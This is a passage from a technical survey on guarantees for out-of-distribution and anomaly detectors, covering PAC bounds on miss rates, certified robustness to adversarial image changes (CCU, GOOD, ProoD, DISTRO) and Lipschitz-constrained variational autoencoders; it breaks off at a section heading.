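Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022) extended the method in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* and tested it on six standard real-world tabular datasets with a target FNR of 5%. The FPR ranged from 0.06% to 85%, depending on the dataset and α. The algorithm chooses a threshold but doesn't change how the detector ranks inputs, so only a better detector can reduce both errors.

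### If the share of anomalies is uncertain

An upper bound α′ on the share of anomalies is enough if the detector is *admissible*, meaning that F_0(t) ≥ F_m(t) at every threshold t. Anomalies are then no more likely than familiar inputs to score at or below any threshold. Using α′ in place of α amounts to counting some familiar inputs as anomalies. For an admissible detector, this raises the estimated FNR, so the algorithm chooses a lower, safer threshold.

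Liu and colleagues expect most reasonable detectors to be admissible. The VAE that rated blurred frames as more normal than clean ones is not, and for such a detector, overestimating α can break the guarantee. The builder can look for this problem without labels by comparing the scores of the clean sample with those of the mixture.

Overestimating α can sharply raise the FPR, even for an admissible detector. Suppose that α is 0.1 and the builder uses 0.11. One in eleven of the supposed anomalies is then a familiar input. Even if the detector ranks every true anomaly above every familiar input, and the samples are unlimited, missing no more than 5% of the supposed anomalies means accepting no more than 55% of familiar inputs. The FPR is then 45%, although a threshold with no errors exists. In the experiments, overestimating α by up to 0.01 raised the FPR by as much as 34 percentage points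 in the 2018 paper and 25 in the 2022 paper.

Underestimating the anomaly fraction leads to missed anomalies. If the builder assumes a fraction of 0.05 for the same perfect ranking, the estimated FNR at thresholds among the anomalies is 2F_a − 1, where F_a is the true FNR. This estimate stays below 5% until the true FNR reaches 52.5%.

The builder has to get the bound α′ from knowledge of the domain or by inspecting part of the mixture, because the samples alone do not determine α. Liu and colleagues explain that the same mixture could consist entirely of anomalies, some of which happen to score like familiar inputs. They cite a proof by Blanchard and co-workers that, for most continuous data, no useful upper confidence bound on α holds without further assumptions. Of the nine estimators they tested, most came closer to the true α as the samples grew, but two tended to underestimate it, and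 none comes with a guaranteed upper bound.

The method also assumes that the familiar inputs in the mixture have the same distribution as the clean sample. If harmless drift raises their scores so that 94% instead of 95% fall below the threshold, the estimated FNR is 9 percentage points too low when α = 0.1 and 99 points too low when α = 0.01.

Such drift can be impossible to recognise. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) constructs a case of harmless drift and a case of contamination by outliers that produce exactly the same distribution of unlabelled data, so no algorithm that uses only those data can distinguish the two cases. In the paper's experiments, drift between training and test data had already raised the FPR to 1.94 times its nominal value.

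### A PAC bound computed from a VAE's own codes

*PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2023) claims a bound on missed detections for a VAE without using any samples of unfamiliar data. The VAE has a 16-number code and was trained on 1,600 images from the driving simulator CARLA. All the images show one stretch of road in dry, bright conditions, so rain, low light or another road counts as OOD. The detector uses the location of an image's code and ignores the reconstruction error.

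The method works as follows:

1. Encode 200 familiar images for calibration and estimate how densely their codes cover each part of the code space.
2. Set a density threshold at the fifth-lowest value among the 200, for a target false-alarm rate of β = 2.75%. The detector flags any code in a less dense place.
3. Draw N codes at random from the VAE's own latent distribution and count the number r that the detector flags.
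4. Compute

ε = (1/N) · (r(1 − β) + ln(1/δ) + √(ln²(1/δ) + 2r(1 − β)·ln(1/δ)))

With N = 10^6 and δ = 10^−6, the detector flagged 43,235 codes (4.32%). The paper reports ε = 0.0433, which it interprets as a bound on the rate of OOD detection failures.

Prashant and Easwaran start from the probability that an input is OOD given that the detector accepts it, P(OOD | accepted), which already differs from the FNR. They point out that sampling OOD codes to estimate it is infeasible, so they instead seek to show that the complement, the probability that an accepted input is familiar, is at least 1 − ε. The argument is sound up to this point. They then treat the detector's rule as a constraint on random samples and apply an optimisation theorem that bounds how often future samples will violate a constraint, given how often past ones did.

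That last step is flawed because every sample comes from the VAE's model of familiar data, so the count estimates how often the detector flags a familiar code. The argument depends on the probability that an accepted input is familiar. That probability also varies with how common OOD inputs are and how often the detector accepts them, and the calculation includes neither.

Two extreme detectors confirm this. A detector that accepts every code misses every OOD input, but r = 0 and the formula gives ε of about 0.00003. If the detector instead flags every code, it misses nothing, but r = N and the formula gives about 0.98. According to the paper, flagging everything would minimise the error to be bounded.

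The number does appear useful as an estimate of the false-alarm rate. If the codes of new familiar images follow the VAE's latent distribution, that rate is about 4.3%, above the 2.75% target. Held-out images would measure it without this assumption. Even as a bound on the false-alarm rate, the formula needs a correction. The factor 1 − β is meant to remove mistaken flags from the count, but β is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags, not the share of flags that are mistaken. For the largest run, the formula gives 0.0431 with this factor, which is below the observed frequency and differs from the printed 0.0433. Without the factor, it gives 0.0443.

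Prashant and Easwaran also ran 500 trials at each of four confidence levels, and the observed frequency exceeded ε less often than δ allows. These trials compare the bound with the share of generated codes that the detector flags, so they cannot show whether it catches rain or darkness. CARLA can produce images of both, but the reported results do not include how many the detector missed.

With a simulator, the builder can easily get a valid bound by generating 1,000 independent rainy scenes, encoding them and counting how many the detector accepts. If it accepts 20, the FNR for that distribution of simulated rain is at most 2.9% with 95% confidence. Whether this bound also holds for real rain depends on how closely the simulation resembles it.

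### When future anomalies differ from the sample

The valid bounds in this section all assume that future anomalies come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. That distribution, P_out, can include many kinds of anomaly, some too rare to appear in the sample. If the detector catches all of 59 independent draws from P_out, the 5% bound applies to the whole mixture, with the rare kinds counted in proportion to how often they occur. The bound no longer applies if those proportions change or a kind outside P_out appears.

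The loss is easy to bound if the change is small. For a new distribution P′_out,

P′_out(B_t) ≤ P_out(B_t) + TV(P_out, P′_out)

so if a tenth of future anomalies are of a new kind, a 5% bound becomes 14.5% at worst. If all of them are new, no bound remains. In the earlier test on handwritten digits, the image error flagged at least 95% of 0s and 2s but only 10% of 9s. A builder who had sampled only 0s and 2s would have had no warning.

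A bound on missed detections can also fail when anomalies shift slightly towards the familiar data. Li and colleagues calibrated PAC-Wrap on 1,000 synthetic anomalies, then moved the test anomalies towards the centre of the familiar data. The guarantees nearly held for shifts of up to 6% of the distance to the centre, but could fail for larger ones. For an ideal score on these data, a 10% shift would raise an FNR of 5% to about 10%.

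Recent work relaxes the assumption in part. Kalan, Neugut and Kpotufe (2025), in *Transfer Neyman-Pearson Algorithm for Outlier Detection*, consider a builder with many anomalies from a related source, such as heavy rainfall at another location, and few or none from the target. They bound the *excess* miss rate, which is how much more the trained detector misses than the best detector in its class with the same limit on false alarms. Up to constants, and with a smooth loss in place of a plain count of misses, the bound is the smaller of

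(1/√n_S)^(1/ρ) + Δ and 1/√n_T

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target anomalies. The *transfer exponent* ρ measures how well progress on the source carries over to the target. Halving the first term takes four times as many source anomalies if ρ = 1, and sixteen times as many if ρ = 2. Δ is the extra loss on the target from using the best source detector, and no number of source anomalies reduces it.

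The algorithm does not need to know ρ or Δ, and it relies on the target anomalies when the source is unhelpful. But a builder who cannot bound ρ and Δ can evaluate only the second term. With the paper's constants and 95% confidence, that term is below 100% only when there are more than 600 target anomalies. Even a small excess over the FNR of the best detector in the class would not imply a low FNR, since that detector might miss most anomalies too.

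Another approach adds artificial anomalies to the known ones. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained on healthy patients and patients with high blood pressure. It may accept a patient with dangerously low blood pressure, because such readings are rare among healthy patients but even rarer among the known anomalies. Adding uniformly random inputs to the anomaly class fixes this. Every region then contains some anomalies, so the classifier learns to flag regions where familiar data are sparse.

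Lau and colleagues prove that the error of a suitable neural network, measured on familiar data and this mixture of known and artificial anomalies, approaches the minimum at the best possible rate. Their result does not bound misses for an arbitrary new kind of anomaly, but the mixture can serve as the reference distribution ν in the earlier bound FNR ≤ K·ν(B_t). If half of the mixture consists of known anomalies, K = 2 is enough when future anomalies resemble the known ones, but K would still be enormous for a new kind of photograph.

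Misleading anomalies can also make a detector worse. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2026) reports experiments in which half of the labelled outliers came from a different distribution than the test outliers. As the difference grew, one method that relied on the labelled outliers began to perform worse than a version that ignored them. The paper's own method performed better than that version throughout, but this experimental result does not bound the miss rate.

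*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) tests whether the next input belongs to a class that has never appeared. Its guarantees allow for new classes, but they too require past and future data to be exchangeable.

An attacker who studies the detector can violate every version of this premise by choosing inputs from its blind set. Liu and colleagues write that "a PAC-style guarantee does not make sense" in adversarial settings, and that these need another form of guarantee.

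## Detectors with certificates against adversarial changes

An attacker can slightly alter an unfamiliar image that a detector would flag so that the detector accepts it. A certificate guarantees that no change up to a stated size can do this for a given image. Four methods published between 2019 and 2023 provide such certificates for detectors that use an image classifier's confidence instead of a reconstruction error.

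A classifier with K classes outputs K probabilities that add up to 1. Its confidence is the largest of them, which is at least 1/K. The detector flags an input when the confidence is too low, so 1 minus the confidence replaces s(x).

Ordinary classifiers are often confident about images that belong to none of their classes. *Outlier exposure* reduces this problem by also training the classifier to give every class the same probability on a large collection of other images. However, a small change to an image can make the classifier confident again. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, test a CIFAR-10 classifier trained this way on a photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of its classes. The classifier has low confidence on the original photograph, but a barely visible change makes it overconfident.

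The *threat model* specifies which changes the attacker may make. Usually the attacker may replace x with any valid image x′ that satisfies

‖x′ − x‖_∞ ≤ ε

where the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. With values between 0 and 1, ε = 0.01 lets every value change by about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps. Some methods instead limit the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary Euclidean distance. Either way, the certificate is an upper bound on the confidence over all allowed x′. If that bound is below the detector's threshold, no allowed change can prevent the alarm.

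These methods certify only OOD images, so they don't stop an attacker from altering familiar images to cause false alarms. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) gives two reasons for this choice: making a classifier robust around familiar images lowers its accuracy, and some altered familiar images should arguably raise an alarm.

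### Low confidence far from the data

The first method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), combines the classifier with two density models. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, fit one density, q_in, to the familiar images and another, q_out, to a training set of OOD images. If c_y(x) is the classifier's probability for class y, CCU outputs

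p(y | x) = (q_in(x)·c_y(x) + q_out(x)/K) / (q_in(x) + q_out(x))

Where q_out is much larger than q_in, every class gets a probability close to 1/K, whatever the classifier outputs.

Each density is a mixture of 100 Gaussians. Meinke and Hein chose Gaussians over VAEs because a VAE offers no direct way to control the likelihood far from its training data. Training keeps every Gaussian in q_out at least twice as wide as any in q_in, so q_in falls off faster with distance. Meinke and Hein prove that the confidence approaches 1/K as x moves away from the data, and give a formula for a distance that guarantees it is close to 1/K.

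CCU also certifies whole balls. To bound q_in/q_out over a ball, one evaluates each Gaussian in q_in at the smallest distance from its centre that the ball allows, and each Gaussian in q_out at the largest. If the resulting bound on the ratio is b, the confidence anywhere in the ball is at most

(1/K)·(1 + Kb)/(1 + b)

Suppose there are ten classes and one input dimension, and q_in and q_out are single Gaussians centred at 0 with standard deviations of 1 and 2. At x = 4 the confidence is at most 10.4%. For the ball from 3.5 to 4.5, the method evaluates q_in at 3.5 and q_out at 4.5. This gives b = 0.055 and a certified upper bound of 14.7% on the confidence. The bound is higher than the actual maximum, which is at most 11.8%, because no single point is at both distances.

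Meinke and Hein measure distance after rescaling the image space to match the variation of familiar images. They used 80 Million Tiny Images as the OOD training set. For the test, they generated 200 images of random pixel noise and found the largest ball around each in which CCU's confidence provably stays within 10% of its minimum. They then searched these balls for images that fool other detectors. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, outlier exposure's AUROC fell from 0.988 on the unaltered noise to 0.000 on the worst images found in the balls, while CCU's stayed at 1.000. On unaltered images of house numbers, CCU's AUROC was 0.982 and outlier exposure's was 0.988.

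The certificates are much less useful for images that resemble the familiar data. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that CCU's guarantees were vacuous for ℓ∞ changes to their test images. Their attack with ε = 0.3 on a CCU model trained on MNIST digits reduced its AUROC on handwritten letters from 0.929 to 0.031.

### Interval bound propagation

GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection), by Bitterwolf and colleagues, certifies balls around natural images. It uses interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces every number in the network with a range that must contain it.

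Take an input with two pixels, x = (0.5, 0.2), and let ε = 0.1. The first pixel then lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second between 0.1 and 0.3. Suppose the network has one hidden layer with two ReLU units and computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.6)

g = 2h₁ − h₂

where g is how far the output for class A exceeds the output for class B. IBP works through the network in order:

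1. The largest value of x₁ − x₂ is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and the smallest is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so h₁ lies between 0.1 and 0.5.
2. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 0.6 lies between −0.1 and 0.3. After the ReLU, h₂ lies between 0 and 0.3.
3. The weight of h₁ in g is positive and the weight of h₂ is negative. The upper bound on g therefore uses the largest h₁ and the smallest h₂: 2 × 0.5 − 0 = 1.0. The lower bound is 2 × 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.1.

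With two classes, the probability of class A is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), which is 62% for the original input. IBP gives upper bounds over the ball of 73% for class A and 52% for class B, so the certified upper bound on the confidence is 73%. The true maximum is 71%, because h₁ can reach 0.5 only if x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.1, and then h₂ is 0.1 instead of 0. IBP ignores such dependencies between units, and the resulting errors can build up over many layers.

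For K classes, GOOD computes an upper bound u_kl on how far the output for class k can exceed the output for class l. It then certifies that

confidence(x′) ≤ max over k of 1 / Σ_l e^(−u_kl)

for every x′ in the ball. An ordinary network would have very loose bounds, so Bitterwolf and colleagues train the network to make them small around OOD images. They used 50 million of the Tiny Images. Some of these show objects from CIFAR-10's own classes, and forcing low confidence on them also lowers the confidence on familiar images. For CIFAR-10 they therefore prefer a version called GOOD₈₀, which minimises the worst-case bound only for the 80% of OOD training images in each batch that have the lowest bounds. For the chimpanzee photograph, it certifies a confidence below 22.7% for every change up to ε = 0.01.

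### The guaranteed AUC

Bitterwolf and colleagues summarise certificates over a test set with a *guaranteed AUC*, the probability that a random familiar image has higher confidence than the certified upper bound for a random OOD image. The true worst-case AUROC is at least this value and at most the AUROC under attack, since an attack may miss the altered images with the highest confidence.

GOOD did best with house numbers as the familiar data. At ε = 0.03, its guaranteed AUC was at least 0.973 on each of four OOD sets not used in training (two of other photographs, one of classrooms and one of noise). The earlier inequality FNR ≤ (1 − A)/α implies that an attacker limited to this ε can get at most 54% of these test images past a detector with an FPR of 5%.

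On MNIST with ε = 0.3, the ordinary AUROC for pictures of clothing was 1.000 and the guaranteed AUC was 0.780. For handwritten letters, the figures were 0.990 and 0.033. A low guaranteed AUC can result from a weak detector or a loose proof. Attacks on the letters reduced the AUROC only to 0.538, so the proof may be loose here.

CIFAR-10 was harder. When Meinke and colleagues evaluated the released GOOD₈₀ model at ε = 0.01, it had an AUROC of 0.872 against CIFAR-100 and a guaranteed AUC of 0.425. It classified 90.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, about five percentage points below an ordinary classifier. When they tried to train GOOD on CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed below 25%.

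### ProoD: a separate certified discriminator

ProoD (Provable out-of-Distribution detector) avoids the loss of accuracy by splitting the work between two networks. A small discriminator estimates the probability d(x) that x is familiar, and an ordinary classifier of any size assigns the class. ProoD combines them as

p(y | x) = d(x)·c_y(x) + (1 − d(x))/K

No probability c_y(x) can exceed 1, so the confidence in the ball is at most

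1/K + (1 − 1/K)·max d(x′)

Only the discriminator needs a certificate. If IBP shows that d(x′) is at most 20% throughout the ball and there are ten classes, the confidence is at most 10% + 0.9 × 20% = 28%.

Meinke and colleagues train a five-layer discriminator to minimise IBP bounds around OOD images at ε = 0.01. They take the OOD training images from OpenImages because the creators of Tiny Images had withdrawn that dataset over offensive labels. The discriminator's final-layer weights are all negative and multiply ReLU outputs, which are never negative. As an input moves far from the data in almost any direction, some of these outputs grow without limit, so d(x) falls to zero and the confidence falls to 1/K. This gives ProoD a distance guarantee like CCU's.

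The discriminator alone is a poor detector, so ProoD also relies on the classifier, which is trained with outlier exposure. Meinke and colleagues add a constant to the discriminator's output to keep it from worsening the classifier's results on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10 the constant is 3, which multiplies the odds that an image is familiar by about 20. This weakens the certificate. In the example, the 20% becomes 83%, and the certified confidence rises from 28% to 85%.

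With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, house numbers as OOD and ε = 0.01, the results were:

| Detector | Ordinary AUROC | Guaranteed AUC | Ordinary miss rate | Miss rate under attack | Guaranteed limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.973 | 0 | 15.4% | 100% | 100% |
| GOOD₈₀, retrained on OpenImages | 0.908 | 0.434 | 26.8% | 48.8% | 100% |
| ProoD | 0.983 | 0.533 | 9.1% | 100% | 100% |
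| ProoD's discriminator alone | 0.726 | 0.656 | 76.9% | 84.2% | 84.9% |

The miss rates, which the paper calls false-positive rates, are for thresholds that accept 95% of familiar images.

ProoD's accuracy was 95.0%, about the same as with outlier exposure alone. Its guaranteed AUC was also positive, whereas outlier exposure has no guarantee. But at the usual threshold, actual attacks got every house-number image past ProoD, so a loose proof cannot explain the failure.

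A detector with a guaranteed AUC of 0.533 can still miss every altered OOD image. Suppose an attacker can raise the confidence on every OOD image to 85%, and 53% of familiar images have higher confidence than that. The worst-case AUC is then 0.53. But a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images has to be below 85%, so the detector also accepts every altered OOD image. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that useful bounds on this miss rate are "beyond all current methods", including their own.

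The discriminator alone has nontrivial bounds, which were better on larger photographs, where the familiar data were nine types of animal from ImageNet. Its miss rate there was guaranteed not to exceed 65% for flowers, 68% for aircraft and 64% for cars. Even without an attack, it missed between 51% and 59% of these images.

### One certified image and all the others

A certificate covers every small change to one OOD image, but not every OOD image. A 32 × 32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible brightness levels. With ε = 0.01, each number can take up to five values, so one certificate can cover about 10^2147 images. Covering all of the roughly 10^7398 possible images would take at least 10^5250 certificates.

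The guaranteed AUC takes the worst case within each ball, then averages over the test set. Meinke and colleagues considered taking the worst case over the OOD images too, but rejected this measure because a single confidently accepted image would bring it close to zero. The same obstacle appears in the argument that no detector can bound its misses for every P_out.

However, certificates can strengthen a bound based on samples. Suppose the builder has independent samples from P_out and counts an image as a miss unless the detector provably flags every input within ε of it. The binomial bound from this count then also limits misses for any distribution that results from changing each draw from P_out by at most ε. The table's 84.9% comes from 1,000 house numbers, so with 95% confidence, an attacker limited to ε = 0.01 can get at most about 87% of such images past the discriminator. The extended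 bound covers small sensor errors and limited attacks, but not a new kind of object.

A certified detector can fail on new kinds of images even without an attack. The discriminator that Meinke and colleagues trained with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data had an AUROC of 0.296 on smoothed random noise, which means it usually rated the noise as more familiar than CIFAR-100 photographs.

### Randomised smoothing and DISTRO

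IBP works best on small networks trained for it. *Randomised smoothing* can certify any classifier, at the cost of running it many times. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input and averages the classifier's output:

G(x) = E[F(x + noise)]

If x moves by a distance r that is small compared with σ, the noisy inputs come from almost the same distribution, so the average barely changes. Each probability in G changes by at most √(2/π)·r/σ.

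Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, use this fact to bound the confidence. If the highest probability p in G(x) is above one half, their theorem gives

confidence(x′) ≤ p + √(2/π)·Φ⁻¹(p)

for every x′ within an ℓ2 distance of σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function. For p = 0.6 and σ = 0.12, the confidence is at most 80% within a distance of 0.03. The certificate applies to the averaged classifier, not the original one. It is also probabilistic in practice, because the builder has to estimate the average from samples. Franco and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each image and allowed a failure probability of 0.1%.

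The theorem is a poor fit for OOD detection. It can never certify a confidence below 50%, and its bound exceeds 100% once p is above about 0.66. It also doesn't cover inputs with p below one half, which are the ones a detector should flag. The limit on how fast G changes holds for every p, so it can bound the scores of these inputs, although Franco and colleagues state that they cannot bound them. With p = 0.15, σ = 0.12 and a fixed distance r = 0.05, this limit gives a confidence of at most 48%. A sharper standard bound for smoothing, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ), gives 27%.

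They gave every uncertified input a score of 0, which counts an uncertified OOD image as perfectly detected. They also applied the upper bound to familiar images, which raises those images' scores. Their headline "guaranteed" AUC of 0.890 for ℓ2 changes on CIFAR-10 is therefore not a lower bound on the AUROC under attack, and it is not comparable with the ℓ∞ figures for GOOD and ProoD.

Their full detector, DISTRO, also has an ℓ∞ certificate, but this comes entirely from ProoD's discriminator, so it needs the same kind of OOD training set. The smoothing bound needs no OOD images. DISTRO also includes a diffusion denoiser, a network trained to remove noise from images. Before classification, DISTRO adds noise to the input and the denoiser removes it in one step, which can also remove much of an attacker's change. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, averaged over several OOD datasets, DISTRO and ProoD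 had the same ordinary AUROC of 0.987 and nearly the same guaranteed AUC, 0.595 and 0.596. Under attack, DISTRO's AUROC was 0.832, compared with 0.642 for ProoD. Part of this improvement may not be real, because the denoiser's randomness makes standard attacks less effective, as Franco and colleagues note.

### Certificates compared with adversarial training

*Adversarial training* trains a network on adversarial examples to make it resistant to them, but it provides no certificate. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, argue that certified detectors cannot compete with adversarially trained ones at ε = 8/255 (about 0.031), a common choice for CIFAR-10. They say this is because the certified methods' training does not optimise only for adversarial examples.

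They don't report a direct comparison, but the published figures support their claim. They trained their detector, ATD, on attacked familiar images, attacked photographs of food and artificial OOD features. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, ATD's average AUROC over eight OOD datasets was 0.943 without an attack and 0.862 when they attacked the OOD images at ε = 8/255. At the same ε, Meinke and colleagues' attacks reduced ProoD's AUROC to 0.410 with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data. The gap is large, although the test sets differ and ProoD's discriminator was trained only for ε = 0.01.

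The best argument for certificates is that nothing else rules out attacks that nobody has tried. The paper that introduced ATOM, an adversarially trained detector, reported near-perfect AUROCs under attack at ε = 8/255. Meinke and colleagues attacked the released CIFAR-10 model with better methods and a smaller ε of 0.01, and its AUROC fell to 0.144 against CIFAR-100 and 0.086 against house numbers. It is especially easy to overestimate the robustness of detectors trained to have constant low confidence around OOD images, because the confidence can be so flat there that a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow, even if a vulnerable point is nearby.

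Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked both familiar and OOD images and found the same problem in earlier defences, most of which did worse than chance. They tested ATD more thoroughly, and its AUROC was 0.861 under one of the tests, AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. That makes ATD the more promising detector in practice, but 0.861 is only an upper limit on its worst-case AUROC. ProoD's guaranteed AUC is a true lower limit, but on CIFAR-10 it gives no useful bound on misses at a 5% FPR. The case for certificates is much stronger on easier tasks such as GOOD's house numbers.

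### Work from 2026

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, report that state-of-the-art detectors are still highly susceptible to attack. Their method, ROSS, adds random noise to an input several times and computes the median score and how much the scores vary. Scores tend to vary more for OOD inputs, so ROSS gives a bonus to inputs with stable scores if their median is already high enough to look familiar. ROSS resists attacks that aim to cause either false alarms or misses, and they describe this resistance as empirical. It improves on earlier methods by up to 0.40 in AUROC.

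*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) offers a certificate for a related task, detecting adversarial inputs to a classifier rather than unfamiliar inputs in general. Its detector provably rejects every adversarial example within a given ℓ2 distance, but also raises some false alarms on clean inputs. The paper contrasts this with an earlier method for the same task by Shumailov and co-workers, which certifies that every input it flags is adversarial but can miss some attacks.

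*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* certifies the false-alarm rate of a detector that keeps learning from unlabelled data, even if an attacker controls the OOD part of that data. In one test, the attacker moved each OOD input three-quarters of the way to its nearest in-distribution neighbour in feature space. The average false-alarm rate fell from 5.8% to 4.5%, but the share of OOD inputs that the detector caught fell from 61.5% to 0.4%.

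## Carrying certificates over to VAE detectors

The certified detectors in the previous section bound how far a small change to an image can raise a classifier's confidence. A VAE detector needs the same kind of bound on its reconstruction error, which attackers can also manipulate. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) reports that attacks on autoencoders can raise the errors of familiar inputs and lower those of anomalies. Adversarial training reduced the errors of familiar inputs again, but they still overlapped with those of anomalies.

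### The certified radius

Suppose the detector decodes the mean code, so that every input has a single reconstruction h(x) = g(f(x)). Let L be a Lipschitz constant of h, for instance the product of the encoder's and the decoder's constants. If an attacker replaces x with x′, the input moves by ‖x′ − x‖ and its reconstruction by at most L times as much. By the triangle inequality,

|s(x′) − s(x)| ≤ (1 + L)·‖x′ − x‖

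A flagged input therefore stays flagged under every change smaller than

(s(x) − t) / (1 + L)

and an accepted input stays accepted under every change up to (t − s(x))/(1 + L).

With s(x) = 6, t = 2 and L = 3, the radius is 4/4 = 1. In a 28 × 28 image with pixel values between 0 and 1, a change of length 1 can alter every pixel by about 9 of the 255 brightness steps. With L = 1,000, the radius is 4/1,001, or about 0.004, which is just enough to cover a one-step change to one pixel.

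The formula can also certify the detector's failures. Bouman and Heskes found unfamiliar inputs that autoencoders reconstruct almost perfectly. If such an input has zero reconstruction error, the detector provably misses everything within a radius of t/(1 + L) around it. This radius is 0.5 when t = 2 and L = 3.

The factor 1 + L is often larger than necessary, because a good VAE's reconstruction tends to move with its input, so the two changes partly cancel in x − h(x). Bounding the Lipschitz constant of x − h(x) directly can give a smaller factor. In the earlier linear VAE with σ² = 1, for example, L is 0.99, so 1 + L is 1.99, but the Lipschitz constant of x − h(x) is 1. Using 1 instead of 1.99 nearly doubles the certified radius.

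### Why L cannot be very small

A VAE that returns the same image for every input has L = 0. Its alarms are very stable, but all it measures is the distance to that image. If a detector accepts two inputs that are D apart, their reconstructions are at least D − 2t apart, so

L ≥ 1 − 2t/D

The more precisely a VAE reproduces distinct familiar inputs, the closer this limit gets to 1.

Even an L of 1 has a cost. Suppose the VAE reconstructs two familiar inputs exactly, and they are D apart. The reconstruction of their midpoint is then at most L·D/2 from each of them, which implies

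s(midpoint) ≤ (D/2)·√(L² − 1)

With L = 1, every point on the straight line between the two inputs has zero error. A small L can thus force the join blindness described earlier. With D = 10 and L = 1.05, the midpoint's error is at most 1.6, so a detector with t = 2 must accept it. A detector can flag inputs between two familiar clusters only if its reconstruction changes faster than the input somewhere, which shrinks the certified radii.

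### Lipschitz-constrained VAEs

In *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021), Barrett, Camuto and colleagues set the Lipschitz constants before training. To give a three-layer network a constant of M, they make each layer's weight matrix orthonormal, so that it cannot stretch distances, and then multiply it by the cube root of M. Their activation function, GroupSort, sorts numbers within groups and cannot stretch distances either.

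They tested these VAEs on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Constants between about 5 and 10 for each network were useful. Lower constants hurt reconstruction too much, and higher constants left the VAEs about as easy to attack as ordinary ones.

Multiplying the encoder's and decoder's constants gives an L between 25 and 100. With s(x) = 6 and t = 2, the certified radius is 0.15 for L = 25 and 0.04 for L = 100. Spread evenly over a 28 × 28 image, these radii equal 1.4 and 0.4 brightness steps per pixel. GOOD and ProoD certify changes of 0.01 per pixel on CIFAR-10, and on a 28 × 28 image such a change can have a length of 0.28. Certifying a change of that length requires an error at least 7.3 above the threshold if L = 25. If L = 100, the error must be at least 28.3 above it, which is more than the greatest possible distance between two such images. The true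 L may be well below the product, but a certificate can only use a proven bound.

Related work runs into the same conflict between smoothness and reconstruction. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation via Lipschitz-Regularised Variational Autoencoders* (2023) fixes the decoder's Lipschitz constant to protect privacy. Inputs with nearby codes must then have similar reconstructions, so the VAE either reconstructs some of them badly or places their codes far from the origin, where the prior has little probability. Barrett and colleagues also saw codes spread out, and countered this by giving the KL term more weight. *Controlling Posterior Collapse by an Inverse Lipschitz Constraint on the Decoder Network* (Kinoshita, Oono and colleagues, 2023) instead sets a minimum on how much the decoder stretches distances, to keep the code from losing information about the input.

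Some methods only encourage smoothness. *Variational Autoencoders* (2021) finds that more noise in the encoder tends to lower the decoder's Lipschitz constant, and *ALIGN-FL* (2025) adds a penalty on the decoder's gradient at sampled codes. Neither guarantees a value for L, so a builder would still have to prove an upper bound after training. The 2021 paper estimated the constants only for fully connected VAEs, because estimating them is computationally demanding.

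### If the encoder samples its code

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) defines a VAE that draws random codes as r-robust to an input change if its reconstruction of the changed input is more likely than not to lie within r of its reconstruction of the original input. Barrett and colleagues replace "more likely than not" with any chosen probability q, and also account for how the change affects the encoder's standard deviations.

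Their bound is simplest if the standard deviations are a fixed vector σ. Let a be the decoder's Lipschitz constant and b that of the encoder's mean. Applying Markov's inequality to the squared distance between two sampled codes shows that the guarantee holds for every change smaller than

√((1 − q)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖²) / b

One experiment in the paper used r = 8, q = 50% and ‖σ‖ = 0.1. For these values the formula gives 0.22 if a and b are both 5, and 0.05 if both are 10. A second bound in the paper is smaller in both cases. The margins estimated by attacking the VAEs were always larger than the bounds, often by a lot.

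This certifies the reconstruction but does not by itself guarantee that an alarm survives. If changing the input by 0.22 moves the reconstruction by 8, the score can fall by as much as 8.22. The original input must therefore score more than 8.22 above the threshold, and even then the alarm is only guaranteed to survive with a probability above one half.

A detector that averages its score over many codes does better. For the proof, write each code as the encoder's mean plus its standard deviations times random noise, and use the same noise for x and x′. The codes then differ only because the encoder's outputs differ. If c is the Lipschitz constant of the standard deviations, the average score changes by at most

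(1 + a·√(b² + c²))·‖x′ − x‖

If the standard deviations are fixed, c = 0 and the factor is 1 + ab, the same as for a detector that decodes the mean code. The builder has to estimate the average from a finite number of codes, so the certificate also needs an allowance for sampling error.

### Interval bounds through an autoencoder

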